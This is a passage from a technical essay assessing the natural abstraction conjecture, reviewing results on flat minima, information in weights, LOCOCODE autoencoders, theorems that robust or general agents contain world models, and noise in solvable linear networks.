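½K[log |w|² + log Tr H − log(K²β/2)],

where K is the number of weights and |w|² is the sum of their squares. (The published proposition has an extra factor of K before the last logarithm, but the proof does not.) A flatter minimum lowers the bound, provided that the weights don't grow enough to offset the gain.

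The other half of the argument concerns a layer that multiplies its input by noisy weights. When the inputs are numerous and uncorrelated, and the layer's activity is roughly Gaussian, the information the layer keeps about its input, plus a measure of the dependence between its units, is about −½ log(1 − e^(−α)) per unit, where α measures the noise in the weights. If every weight tolerates random changes of about 10 per cent, this is 3.3 bits per unit. If α is 1, which makes the typical change larger than the weight itself, it is about a third of a bit. In a network of several layers, the layer with the lowest limit also limits how much information about the input later layers can keep, although this bound may be far from tight.

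Achille and Soatto tested this by training digit classifiers on images with ten small squares placed at random. They limited the information in the weights by adding noise to them, then trained a second network to estimate how much information about the squares the representation contained. When the weights held less information, the representation contained less about the squares but kept the information about the digit. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces and reconstructed the faces from its representation. As they tightened the limit, the backgrounds and hairstyles in the reconstructions became more random, but the facial features remained.

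These experiments support the step from weights to representations. They don't test the whole argument, because the experimenters imposed the limit directly rather than relying on ordinary training to find flat minima. The estimates of what the representation revealed were also not guaranteed to be accurate.

The noise raises another difficulty, because a trained network normally has fixed weights. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) acknowledge in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that the mutual information between such a network's input and output is degenerate, even infinite. A network with continuous activity can keep every detail of its input in decimal places that no later layer uses. The paper replaces this quantity with an "effective information" in the activations and relates it to how far one can perturb the weights before performance suffers. This is reasonable,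 since details that a slight disturbance would destroy are of little use to the rest of the network. But the theorem then concerns only what a network keeps robustly, not everything that someone could recover from it.

The argument also covers less than Wentworth's conjecture, which extends to evolution and markets. According to *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), the connection between weights and representations is specific to the functions that deep networks implement, and doesn't hold in general. It depends on the weights multiplying the input, so that imprecision in the weights becomes noise in the input. A genome doesn't multiply what an animal sees, so getting from robust genes to simple perceptions would require a new argument.

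Encrypted twins are a problem for the argument even in neural networks. Achille and Soatto point out that if a representation is sufficient, minimal and invariant, so is any reversible recoding of it. They propose choosing the recoding whose units are as independent as possible, a property they call disentanglement. This can rule out some rotations, since mixing independent quantities usually makes the resulting units dependent, but it doesn't rule out the ten-digit scrambler. If all 1,024 numbers are equally likely, so are their scrambled codes, and the scrambled digits are therefore exactly as independent as the original ones.

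The copying networks rank differently depending on how we measure flatness. Noise proportional to a weight leaves a weight of zero unchanged, and half the weights in the plain and stretched networks are zero. So Achille and Soatto's measure of information, before they simplify it, assigns these two networks less information than the rotated twin, whose weights are all non-zero. The trace instead penalises the stretch but not the rotation. The simplified bound does the same, because it depends on the weights only through their total size and the trace. Flatness can therefore favour keeping separate quantities in separate units, but only when we perturb each weight in proportion to its own size.

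### Sensitivity in trained networks

Later work has tested a related claim on ordinary trained networks. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, define compression as a weak response to small changes in the input. Their argument, which builds on earlier work by Ma and Ying, uses the fact that the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. A small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to W, so an output that barely responds to changes in W can barely respond to changes in the input. In symbols,

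|∇ₓf| ≤ (|W| / |x|) · |∇_W f|.

When the fit is perfect, the trace of the Hessian measures the average squared size of such gradients, as it does for the copying networks. It therefore sets an upper limit on the average sensitivity to the input, but the limit also depends on |W| and |x|.

This limit is not very informative for the copying networks. If the inputs are the four points (±1, ±1), the limit is 2 for the plain network and about 141 for the stretched twin, but the true sensitivity is 1 for both because they compute the same function. Any measure that only compares inputs with outputs cannot distinguish the twins from the plain network. Chen and colleagues also define a network-wide version that adds up the output's sensitivity to the input of every layer. It equals 2 for the plain and rotated networks and 11 for the stretched one, so it again detects the stretch but not the rotation.

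They trained an image network, VGG-11, on small photographs at three learning rates and averaged the results over five random starting points. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima and stronger compression. Varying the batch size instead gave broadly the same pattern, though with batches of 32 one measure of compression kept changing after the flatness had levelled off. They also found a positive relationship between flatness and compression across 181 pretrained vision transformers, after adjusting both for the size of the weights.

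This is better evidence for premise 4 than the mixed results on generalisation, because it concerns how networks process their inputs. But it is correlational, and the learning rate might affect flatness and compression separately. Chen and colleagues also say that their bounds don't guarantee compression. They warn that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, large weights can make a minimum look flat when it isn't in any useful sense, and they computed the transformers' sharpness as if the loss were squared error.

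The conjecture also depends on which differences between inputs a network ignores. Chen and colleagues measure something close to this with local dimensionality, which is high when a network responds about equally in many directions and low when it responds in only a few. They could not bound it by sharpness, because it depends on the ratios between the responses and not on their size. Flatness can limit the total response without determining whether the network keeps information about the position of a cat or the arrangement of its hairs.

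### Searching for flat minima on purpose

The idea that flatness could produce meaningful representations is much older than Wentworth's conjecture. *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1999) describes low-complexity coding and decoding, a method that trains autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their inputs) with an algorithm that searches explicitly for flat minima. The algorithm looks for a large box in parameter space, with sides parallel to the parameter axes, inside which the network's behavior barely changes. It does this by adding a penalty to the loss that falls as the volume of the box grows.

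The best experiment used a grid of 5 × 5 pixels. Each of the ten possible bars, five horizontal and five vertical, appeared independently with probability 1/5. The network had 25 hidden units and was trained on 500 random patterns, with no labels and no indication that the images consisted of bars. Training effectively removed 15 of the hidden units, and each of the remaining ten represented one bar. Adding noise and varying the brightness of the bars did not prevent this.

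Bars are close to natural latents in this small world. Once we know which bars are present, every pixel is determined, so knowing one pixel gives no further information about another. We can also infer a bar from any four of its five pixels. If all four are lit, the bar is almost certainly present, because otherwise the four bars that cross it at those pixels would all have to be present, which has a probability of 0.0016. Here, selecting for flatness did lead a network to represent natural abstractions, and in separate units.

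But ordinary training failed on the same task. Standard backpropagation (gradient descent without the flatness penalty) removed no hidden units, whether the network had 25, 15 or 10, and produced unstructured weights. Two standard statistical methods also failed to separate the bars. Any preference ordinary training has for broad minima was too weak or of the wrong kind here.

The shape of the box probably explains part of the difference. One term in the penalty measures the overlap between the outgoing weights of different hidden units, ignoring their signs. In the copying networks, the overlap is 0 for the plain network and the stretched twin, and 0.96 out of a possible 1 for the rotated twin. This term therefore biases the search toward the network that keeps its quantities separate. Ordinary gradient descent on a linear network has no such bias, because rotating the starting representation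 just rotates the training path. The experiments support a version of premise 4 in which breadth means a large box aligned with the parameters, but the trace and the learning coefficient measure a different kind of breadth.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also obtained interpretable features from real data. On patches of an aerial photograph of a village, between 9 and 11 of the 25 hidden units remained, and these detected bright spots against dark surroundings. On recordings of vowels, one unit responded strongly to "heed" and "hid", and others apparently identified speakers. A simple classifier using these codes misclassified 42 per cent of test examples, compared with 49 to 56 per cent for standard networks of the same general type. Their companion paper, *LOCOCODE performs nonlinear ICA without knowing the number of sources*, describes how the method separates mixed signals when the data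 have a few simple causes.

Their simplest experiments suggest some caution, because the flattest representation depended on the scale of the inputs and the number of hidden units available. In two of these experiments, the data consisted of eight equally likely inputs, which carry three bits of information. When the input values were 0.2 and 0.8 and the network had five hidden units, it usually learned a compact code of three binary units. When the values were 0 and 1 and the network had eight hidden units, it almost always used a separate unit for each input. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain that connections from a zero-valued input need little precision, so the second code takes little information to specify. They also warn that the method may fail when the causes are hard to compute from the input, or when many causes affect each input value.

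### What the training task leaves out

An autoencoder must reproduce its whole input, so the bars were useful for its task. Most tasks require much less information about the world. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as anything independent of the task, and a minimal representation discards as much information about nuisances as possible. This is the main objection to using minimality as a route to natural abstractions. A tree behind a dog is a good natural abstraction, since many parts of the picture reveal that it is there. But if trees are equally common behind dogs and cats, a minimal classifier of dogs and cats will not represent the tree. The random backgrounds in the reconstructed faces are an example of this loss.

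Suppose a network reads 1,000 flips of the coin of unknown bias and must report whether most were heads. Its minimal sufficient representation is a single bit, the majority result. As we saw, two batches of flips share about 3.9 bits, and the majority result leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained, so it is a poor natural latent. Selection for flat minima would not favor keeping the rest of the shared information.

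A minimal representation can also contain information that is not a natural abstraction. If the task is to report the seventeenth flip, the minimal representation is the result of that flip. No other flip in the batch reveals it, and it has no special relevance to any future batch.

Minimal representations and natural latents coincide when the task is to predict one part of the world from another. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent Λ, and a network must give the full probability distribution of X₂ after seeing X₁. By mediation, X₁ matters to the prediction only through Λ, so the network needs nothing else. By redundancy, different values of Λ lead to different values of X₂, so the network can't merge them. Its minimal sufficient representation is therefore Λ, up to invertible recoding.

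In the approximate case, a network that must predict the second 1,000 flips from the first 1,000 has the exact number of heads in the first batch as its minimal sufficient representation. Someone who had seen only the second batch would need about 6 more bits to specify that number, so most of its detail is not redundant. But the fine detail hardly improves the predictions, and a limit on information would probably remove it first.

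So broadness could lead to natural abstractions if it favours minimal representations and the task requires predicting enough of the world. A language model or a network that predicts video is a better candidate than a network that sorts pictures into two classes. Achille and Soatto left open what happens when someone uses a representation optimal for one task on a different one. This is a large omission for the conjecture, because natural abstractions are supposed to be useful to many learners with different tasks, while a minimal representation is fitted only to its own task.

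## What robust strategies are and what they force an agent to represent

The conjecture's second argument starts from robustness instead of breadth. Premise 3 is that selection favours strategies that still perform well when the data or environment changes, and premise 5 is that such strategies constrain representations. Since 2024, several theorems have supported a version of premise 5. They show that an agent that performs well under enough changes must hold certain information about its world, but they don't establish what form that information takes in the agent.

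### Five kinds of change

"Robust" can refer to at least five kinds of change:

- **Input noise:** random errors in the inputs, such as static on a camera image.
- **Adversarial inputs:** small changes to an input that someone has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
- **Resampled data:** new examples from the same environment.
- **A shifted environment:** a lasting change in how the environment produces its data, as when a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment.
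- **A wider range of tasks:** new goals in an unchanged environment.

A strategy that survives the worst change within some limit also survives random changes within that limit. Apart from this case, we can usually infer little about one kind of robustness from another.

Wentworth's argument for premise 3 covers resampled data but not a shifted environment. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and the barometer in the hall usually reads low on rainy days. This correlation persists across samples, so an agent that relies on it will do well on every new sample. But if someone jams the barometer at "low", the agent will carry an umbrella every day.

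*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that this obstacle is general. To cope with a jammed barometer, the agent must know whether rain causes low readings or low readings cause rain. Without further assumptions, even unlimited data on how often rain and low readings occur together cannot show which causes which. Readings from the shifted environment could in principle show this, even without a record of the weather. So premise 3 is plausible mainly for shifts that the selection process encounters, such as droughts in a species' history.

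### Why behaviour cannot expose an encrypted twin

An encrypted twin gives the same output as the original network for every input. If we add the same noise to an input for both networks, they still give the same answer. The same adversarial change does the most damage to both. They make the same decisions and mistakes on new samples and in shifted environments. A network that can pursue several goals receives the goal as part of its input, so a wider range of tasks doesn't distinguish the two either.

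Robust behaviour can still constrain what a representation contains. The output depends on the input only through the representation, so two inputs with the same representation must get the same output. An agent that needs to respond differently to two situations must represent them differently. More varied shifts or tasks require more differences in response, which forces the agent to keep more distinctions. But any reversible re-encoding of the representation keeps the same distinctions, so this argument doesn't determine which encoding the agent uses.

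Selection can separate the twins if it also acts on their internals. The plain network stores a number from 0 to 1,023 as ten binary digits, and its twin scrambles those digits. If internal noise flips one stored digit at random, the root-mean-square error in the plain network's number is about 187. In the twin, the same noise changes nine of the ten digits after unscrambling, and the error is about 561. For example, a flip that turns 0 into 1 in the plain network might turn it into 1,022 in the twin. If the network had to work despite such noise, selection would favour the plain version over this scrambler.

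If learners can be retrained after the environment changes, a network that gradient descent can adjust quickly also has an advantage over one that behaves identically but adjusts slowly. Wentworth may have had something like internal noise in mind when he listed "robust circuits". The theorems below concern only the behaviour of a fixed policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

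### Shifted environments and causal models

Richens and Everitt's main theorem concerns what an agent must know to handle shifts like the jammed barometer. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A shift is an intervention, which changes a variable from outside and lets the consequences spread along the arrows. They also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs at random with known probabilities, to cover input noise, and they count adversarial changes to inputs as interventions.

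The agent makes a single decision. It knows which intervention has happened but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility it gets and the most it could have got in the changed environment. The theorem also covers an agent that copes with shifts without knowing what they are, because it could also cope if it knew.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and the agent scores 1 if it carries an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry one. With the barometer jammed, the reading carries no information, so the agent should leave the umbrella at home. Now suppose that someone also makes it rain on a randomly chosen fraction q of days. The chance of rain becomes

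q + 0.3(1 − q),

which reaches one half when q is about 0.29. An optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella at that point. An observer who knows only the switching point can work backwards and find that it normally rains on 30 per cent of days.

For almost all environments that meet the assumptions, enough switching points determine every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the utility. If the agent has a small regret instead of none, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the regret, and the recovered model may lack the weakest arrows. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables, and compared the errors at different levels of regret. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts. They conclude that the agent's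 policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which excludes most of what animals and robots do, although Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this condition. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. Most importantly, the agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including variables it can't observe. (A local intervention replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone.) No animal has faced anything like this range of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to contain less complete models, which seems right, but the theorem doesn't determine which parts would be missing.

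There is also a problem with using this theorem to support premise 6. The theorist chooses the variables before the interventions begin, so the theorem shows that the agent has information about how those variables are related, but not that the agent's own representation divides the world into the same variables. The recovered model also contains everything that influences the utility, even if nothing else in the world carries information about it. For example, if the utility depended on the seventeenth flip of a coin, the model would include that flip.

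### A wider range of goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent observes the state, follows a deterministic policy, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

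The theorem assumes a limit on the agent's failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. Under that assumption, its choices determine an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method resembles the umbrella example. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent succeeds if it steps left first and the door then opens at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or if it steps right first and the door then opens more than k times. An optimal agent's first step reveals which outcome is more likely. If the door opens on 30 per cent of pulls, the agent will switch from right to left as k rises past about 30.

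For a transition with a probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.068. The bound is about the same for a much less reliable agent with deeper goals. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 1,001, the error is at most 0.065. But the agent can remain ignorant of rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error could be 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, even with a failure rate of zero at depth 101.

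Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability, so their result requires competence at deeper goals. This requirement is more demanding than the Good Regulator theorem's, which a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy.

They also tested the method on an agent that broke the assumptions, trained on records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which average regret stayed within 0.04. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, at least in small environments.

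Richens and colleagues combine their two theorems to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the weather and the barometer reading are both part of the current state. An agent that knows how each state leads to the next can plan for any goal without knowing whether the rain causes the reading or the reading causes the rain. It needs to know the causal direction only when someone interferes with one of them.

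A single goal requires much less information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reports that an optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while specifying all the transition probabilities could take 1,900 separate numbers. So the detailed model in the 2025 theorem comes from the range of goals, not from optimality. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) studies how a language model can serve as a model of only part of the world.

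### What it takes to contain a model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues use "world model" for any approximation of the transition probabilities, which their method extracts from the agent's policy. The theorem therefore requires less than the title suggests, which is something like a simulator inside the agent. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy for choosing actions can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model.

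A proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the difference clear. Cifuentes notes that with no time limit, an agent can achieve the goals in the proof as often as possible by choosing only its first step intelligently and moving at random afterwards. If it keeps trying, it will eventually pull the lever 100 times, and nothing it does affects how often the door opens.

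We could therefore build an optimal agent for these goals from a lookup table and a random walk. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 possible transitions. With 50 attempts at each, the table needs about 100,000 one-bit answers to questions about whether a transition happens more than k times. The agent would contain nothing that predicts the next state. It would contain a world model only in the sense that someone could recover the transition probabilities from these answers, much as they could work out chess players' ratings from a list of results.

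Interpretability researchers who look for a world model inside a network usually try to read it from the network's internal activity, then change that activity to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. Richens and colleagues note that their method starts from the policy instead, so it works even when nobody can see inside the agent. For the same reason, it can't detect encryption. An agent and its encrypted twin give the same answers to every question, so the method recovers the same model from both.

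Cifuentes also removes several of the original assumptions. The agent may act at random, provided its failure rate δ is below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent could toss a coin at the first step and still succeed at half the best possible rate without revealing anything. For 100 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, his bound on the error is about 0.074.

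Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The lever goals are simple to describe, but writing them out in full means listing every possible order of successes and failures. He instead offers a deterministic agent a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24), so the agent's choice changes when s goes from three to four. With many such pairs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the original bound.

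Cifuentes's extension to hidden states is less useful for the conjecture. The agent no longer observes the true state, but its goals still refer to it. Even if every state looks the same, an optimal agent must choose as though it knew the hidden transition probabilities, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that it disappears if the goals refer only to observations. Such an agent could then be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states.

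### Bets, regret and memory

Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* uses goals of that kind, which concern future observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. Before the agent carries out the actions, it bets on whether the result will fall in that set, and succeeds if the bet is right. The bet has no effect on the environment. The agent may randomize its bets, and the theorems require a limit only on its average regret over a chosen distribution of situations and tests.

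Suppose the more likely result has probability ½ + m, where m is called the margin. An agent that always bets correctly succeeds with that probability. If it makes the wrong bet with probability w, its success rate falls by 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, which gives

regret = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

He writes c for the factor that multiplies w. With a margin of 0.25, the best success rate is 0.75, and an agent that always bets wrong has a success rate of 0.25. That agent loses two thirds of the achievable success, so c = 4(0.25)/1.5 = 0.667. When the margin is close to zero, a wrong bet barely lowers the success rate, so low regret doesn't limit how often the agent bets wrong.

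First, an agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly on tests that are not close to a coin flip. Suppose its average regret is 0.02 and half the tests have margins of at least 0.25. Its chance of a wrong bet on those tests is then at most 0.02/(0.5 × 0.667), or 6 per cent. To bet this well, it needs information about the future, but only about which side of one half each probability lies on. Nayebi proves that even perfect bets may not reveal the probabilities themselves. For example, an agent that is 60 per cent sure of a result can make the same bet every time as one that is 90 per cent sure.

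To recover the probabilities, he adds bets against lotteries with known odds. These serve the same purpose as the ticket prices in the earlier coin example. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For ten lotteries and no regret, this corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. A regret of only 0.01 raises it to 0.15.

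Nayebi proves a version of the 2025 theorem for agents that can observe the true state, assuming a limit only on average regret. This is more realistic than limiting regret on every goal, but the conclusion is weaker. His bound on the average error includes a term δ̄/c, which doesn't shrink as the goals become deeper. With an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, this term is 0.03. In an environment with 100 states, the transition probabilities average 0.01, so guessing zero for all of them would give a smaller average error than the bound allows. The theorem is informative only when regret is small compared with typical transition probabilities.

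The memory theorem comes closest to premise 5. For example, a robot might be in one of two corridors that look the same. In the first, turning left leads to a charger with probability 0.75, and in the second with probability 0.25. The robot can tell the corridors apart only by remembering how it got there. If its memory is the same in both, it must bet on the charger with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the robot's chances of being wrong in the two corridors add up to 1, so they average one half, and its average regret on this pair is at least c/2.

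Now let q be the fraction of draws in which two conditions hold: the agent's memory confuses a pair of histories, and the test is one on which they call for opposite bets with at least the chosen margin. Then

average regret ≥ q · c/2.

With a margin of 0.25, an agent that confuses relevant histories on 10 per cent of draws has an average regret of at least 0.1 × 0.667/2, or 0.033. If we measure a lower regret, we can conclude that its memory confuses them on fewer than 10 per cent of draws.

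This argument is simple and convincing, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose an agent sees ten random binary digits, then a blank screen, and later must bet on whether a particular digit was a 1. If its memory drops the tenth digit, it guesses on a tenth of the tests, and its average regret is 0.05. But two histories drawn at random rarely agree on the other nine digits, so the theorem guarantees only that regret is at least about 0.00002. An evaluator can raise this bound to 0.025 by pairing histories that differ only in the tenth digit. To do so, the evaluator must know in advance which distinction to look for, which may be difficult in a realistic environment.

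The memory theorem also gives the same result whether the agent encrypts its memory or stores it plainly. If the agent scrambles its ten digits before storing them, two histories have the same scrambled memory exactly when they had the same original memory, so the fraction q and the regret don't change.

### Modularity without separate parts

*What Capable Agents Must Know* also derives a result about modularity. Suppose the tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about navigation and tests about food. Applying the memory theorem to each block shows that an agent with low overall regret can't confuse many histories that matter to any one of them. If block i makes up a fraction pᵢ of the tests, the confusions relevant to that block occur on at most

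2δ̄ / (pᵢc)

of the draws from it. With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25, the limit is about 3 per cent for a block that makes up 90 per cent of the tests, and 30 per cent for one that makes up the remaining 10 per cent. The agent can therefore be quite forgetful about things it seldom needs.

Nayebi calls this informational modularity, meaning that the memory keeps the distinctions each block requires, but not necessarily in separate places. If each digit in the ten-digit task is its own block, the scrambled memory satisfies the result because it determines every digit, even though no single unit carries any information about any digit. The result therefore doesn't establish modularity in Wentworth's sense.

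A further corollary concerns agents that face changing conditions. Suppose that, given the same observation and the same test, an agent should bet one way in a season of plenty and the opposite way in a season of scarcity. To keep its regret low, the agent must remember which season it is in. Nayebi compares the functional role of such persistent variables to that of moods and drives in animals. The comparison is reasonable as a description of what information the agent retains. But moods are also supposed to influence many kinds of behaviour through a common mechanism, whereas the corollary requires only that the information is stored somewhere in memory.

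### When two memories must agree

Nayebi's Corollary 5 comes closest to the convergence that Wentworth wants to explain. It concerns two agents that face the same distribution of situations and tests. For each history, we can write down which confident bet each test calls for, if any, with "confident" meaning that the margin is at least some fixed value. Call this list the history's profile. The corollary assumes that

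1. both agents can achieve average regret as close to zero as we like;
2. each agent's memory is minimal, so two histories with the same profile always leave the same memory;
3. whenever two histories have different profiles, there is some chance of a test on which they call for opposite confident bets.

The first and third assumptions force each agent to distinguish any two histories with different profiles, and the second prevents it from making any further distinctions. Both memories therefore sort the histories into the same groups, so each is an invertible recoding of the other on the situations that the evaluation covers.

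Two agents can pass this test even if one encrypts its memory. Suppose that in the ten-digit task one agent stores the digits plainly and the other scrambles them. Both have zero regret, and neither stores any information beyond the digits. Any two different histories differ in at least one digit, so they require opposite bets on some test. All three assumptions hold, and the scrambling is the recoding that connects the two memories. The corollary therefore counts the two agents as agreeing, although the conjecture was supposed to rule out this kind of difference.

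The assumptions are also more restrictive than they look. They work well for the ten digits because every answer is certain, but they exclude the coin with an unknown bias. Suppose the agent sees 1,000 flips and bets on the next one, with a margin of 0.25. The better bet is tails after 400 heads and heads after 600, but neither bet is confident enough to meet the margin, so the two batches have the same profile. Minimality then requires the agent to treat them as the same, and by the memory theorem its average regret on the pair is about 0.17, which contradicts the first assumption.

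Adding more tests about future flips doesn't help. If the tests distinguish any batches, the profile must change between two neighbouring counts somewhere from 0 to 1,000 heads. But the predictions from neighbouring counts are too similar to justify opposite confident bets, so the third assumption fails. The same problem is likely for anything that varies gradually, including temperature, a standard example of a natural abstraction. A version of the corollary with tolerances might handle these cases, and would be more useful to the conjecture than the exact version.

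Minimality is the most important assumption because the corollary doesn't derive it from performance. An agent that remembers every observation can also have zero regret, and its memory may differ from a minimal one by far more than a recoding. Something other than performance would have to remove the excess. One candidate is flat minima, which Achille and Soatto argue limit how much information about the input a network can keep. Robustness would then determine the least a representation must contain, and the breadth of the minimum would limit how much more it could hold. This is a plausible reading of Wentworth's "some combination", but the limit from breadth is approximate and does not apply specifically to the distinctions that the tests leave out.

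Even an exactly minimal memory would be minimal only relative to the tests. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. If two agents with minimal memories only ever have to report the seventeenth flip of a coin, their representations will agree perfectly, but the result of that flip is not a natural abstraction.

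## Parameter noise, input noise and training noise in solvable networks

For linear networks such as the copying networks, theorists can calculate exactly which representations some forms of broadness and robustness favour. These networks can compute only linear functions, but we can still use them to test premises 4 and 5 because we can recode their hidden layers without changing the output.

### From flat minima to smooth functions

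Broadness and robustness are linked through the first layer, where a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turned this into the limit on input sensitivity that Chen and colleagues later applied to image networks. Let the first layer compute z = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the network's output f with respect to z. Then

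∇_W f = g xᵀ, so |∇_W f| = |g| · |x|

∇ₓf = Wᵀg, so |∇ₓf| ≤ |W| · |g|

|∇ₓf| ≤ (|W| / |x|) · |∇_W f|.

The second line holds because W multiplies a vector's length by at most |W|, the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The third line follows from the other two.

Suppose the network has one output, fits every training example exactly and has the same squared-error loss as the copying networks. The average of |∇_W f|² is then at most the trace of the Hessian, so squaring the inequality and averaging over the data gives

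average |∇ₓf|² ≤ (|W|² / min |x|²) · Tr H.

This limit is informative only if W is not too large and no input is too close to zero.

The converse is false, because a network at a sharp minimum can also compute a smooth function. The stretched twin, for example, is exactly as smooth as the plain copying network, but its trace is 50 times larger. For this reason, Ma and Ying accept that good generalisation does not require flatness.

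They also measured sensitivity to the parameters and to the inputs in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and in a VGG-11 network trained on small photographs. The two sensitivities correlated strongly across solutions found with different learning rates and batch sizes, and large learning rates and small batches tended to lower both. To derive a bound on generalisation error from smoothness, they assume that almost every test input lies within a short distance δ of some training input. The main term in the bound grows as δ², so the bound is useful mainly for data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

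This link doesn't take us as far as the representation, since every encrypted twin is as smooth as the original network.

### Solutions with equal loss

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out what various kinds of noise do to representations in a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x. They first described every pair of matrices that achieves the lowest possible training loss, then picked out smaller families:

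- **General linear solutions** are all the pairs with the lowest loss.
- **Least-squares solutions** also make |W₂W₁|² as small as possible, so the network ignores any direction of input that never occurs in the training data.
- **Minimum representation-norm solutions** minimise |W₁X|² + |W₂|² among the pairs with the lowest loss. The columns of X are the training inputs, so W₁X contains the representation of each one.
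- **Minimum weight-norm solutions** minimise |W₁|² + |W₂|² instead.

The first two families allow almost any representation. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a network had to learn where 16 items belong in a hierarchy, for example that a pea is a plant and a vegetable but not an animal. They found an optimal network whose hidden activity for the 16 items formed a picture of an elephant.

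Braun and colleagues compare representations using a similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the representations of every pair of inputs. Rotating a representation leaves this matrix unchanged, but stretching it usually changes the matrix. They call the representations in the two minimum-norm families task-specific, because the training data completely determine the similarity matrix. They call those in the other two families task-agnostic, because the matrix depends on which of the many optimal sets of weights the network has.

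A small example shows what "task-specific" means here. Suppose a network learns that a canary is an animal that can fly and a salmon is an animal that can swim. If the three outputs stand for "animal", "flies" and "swims", the targets are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the cosine between the two representations is about 0.27 whatever input codes we give the two animals, provided neither code is a multiple of the other. This is because, when a network can fit its targets exactly, the similarity matrix of its representations in this solution is the square root of the targets' similarity matrix. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarity also depends on the input codes.

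### Which noise constrains the representation

Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every input number raises the expected loss by

½σ²|W₂W₁|².

The effect of input noise depends only on the product of the two matrices, so it is the same for networks that compute the same function with different weights. Input noise selects the least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any representation. To study generalisation, Braun and colleagues looked for the solutions to a first task that also have the lowest error on a second, unseen dataset, and found that these allow task-agnostic representations too.

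Noise in the parameters has a different effect. Noise in W₁ reaches the output through W₂, so the damage it does is proportional to |W₂|². Noise in W₂ multiplies the representation, so its damage is proportional to |W₁X|². With suitable variances for the two layers, the expected loss depends on the weights only through

|W₁X|² + |W₂|²,

which is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Robustness to parameter noise therefore requires a task-specific representation.

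Both layers have to be noisy for this to work. If only W₁ were noisy, we could keep reducing the damage by enlarging the representation and shrinking W₂ to compensate, so no solution would be best. When both are noisy and their contributions to the damage are balanced, rescaling the layers slightly raises one contribution by as much as it lowers the other. The only remaining freedom that affects the representations of the training inputs is rotation.

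Input noise damages all three copying networks equally, but noise in the weights damages the stretched twin about 50 times as much as the other two, as their traces showed.

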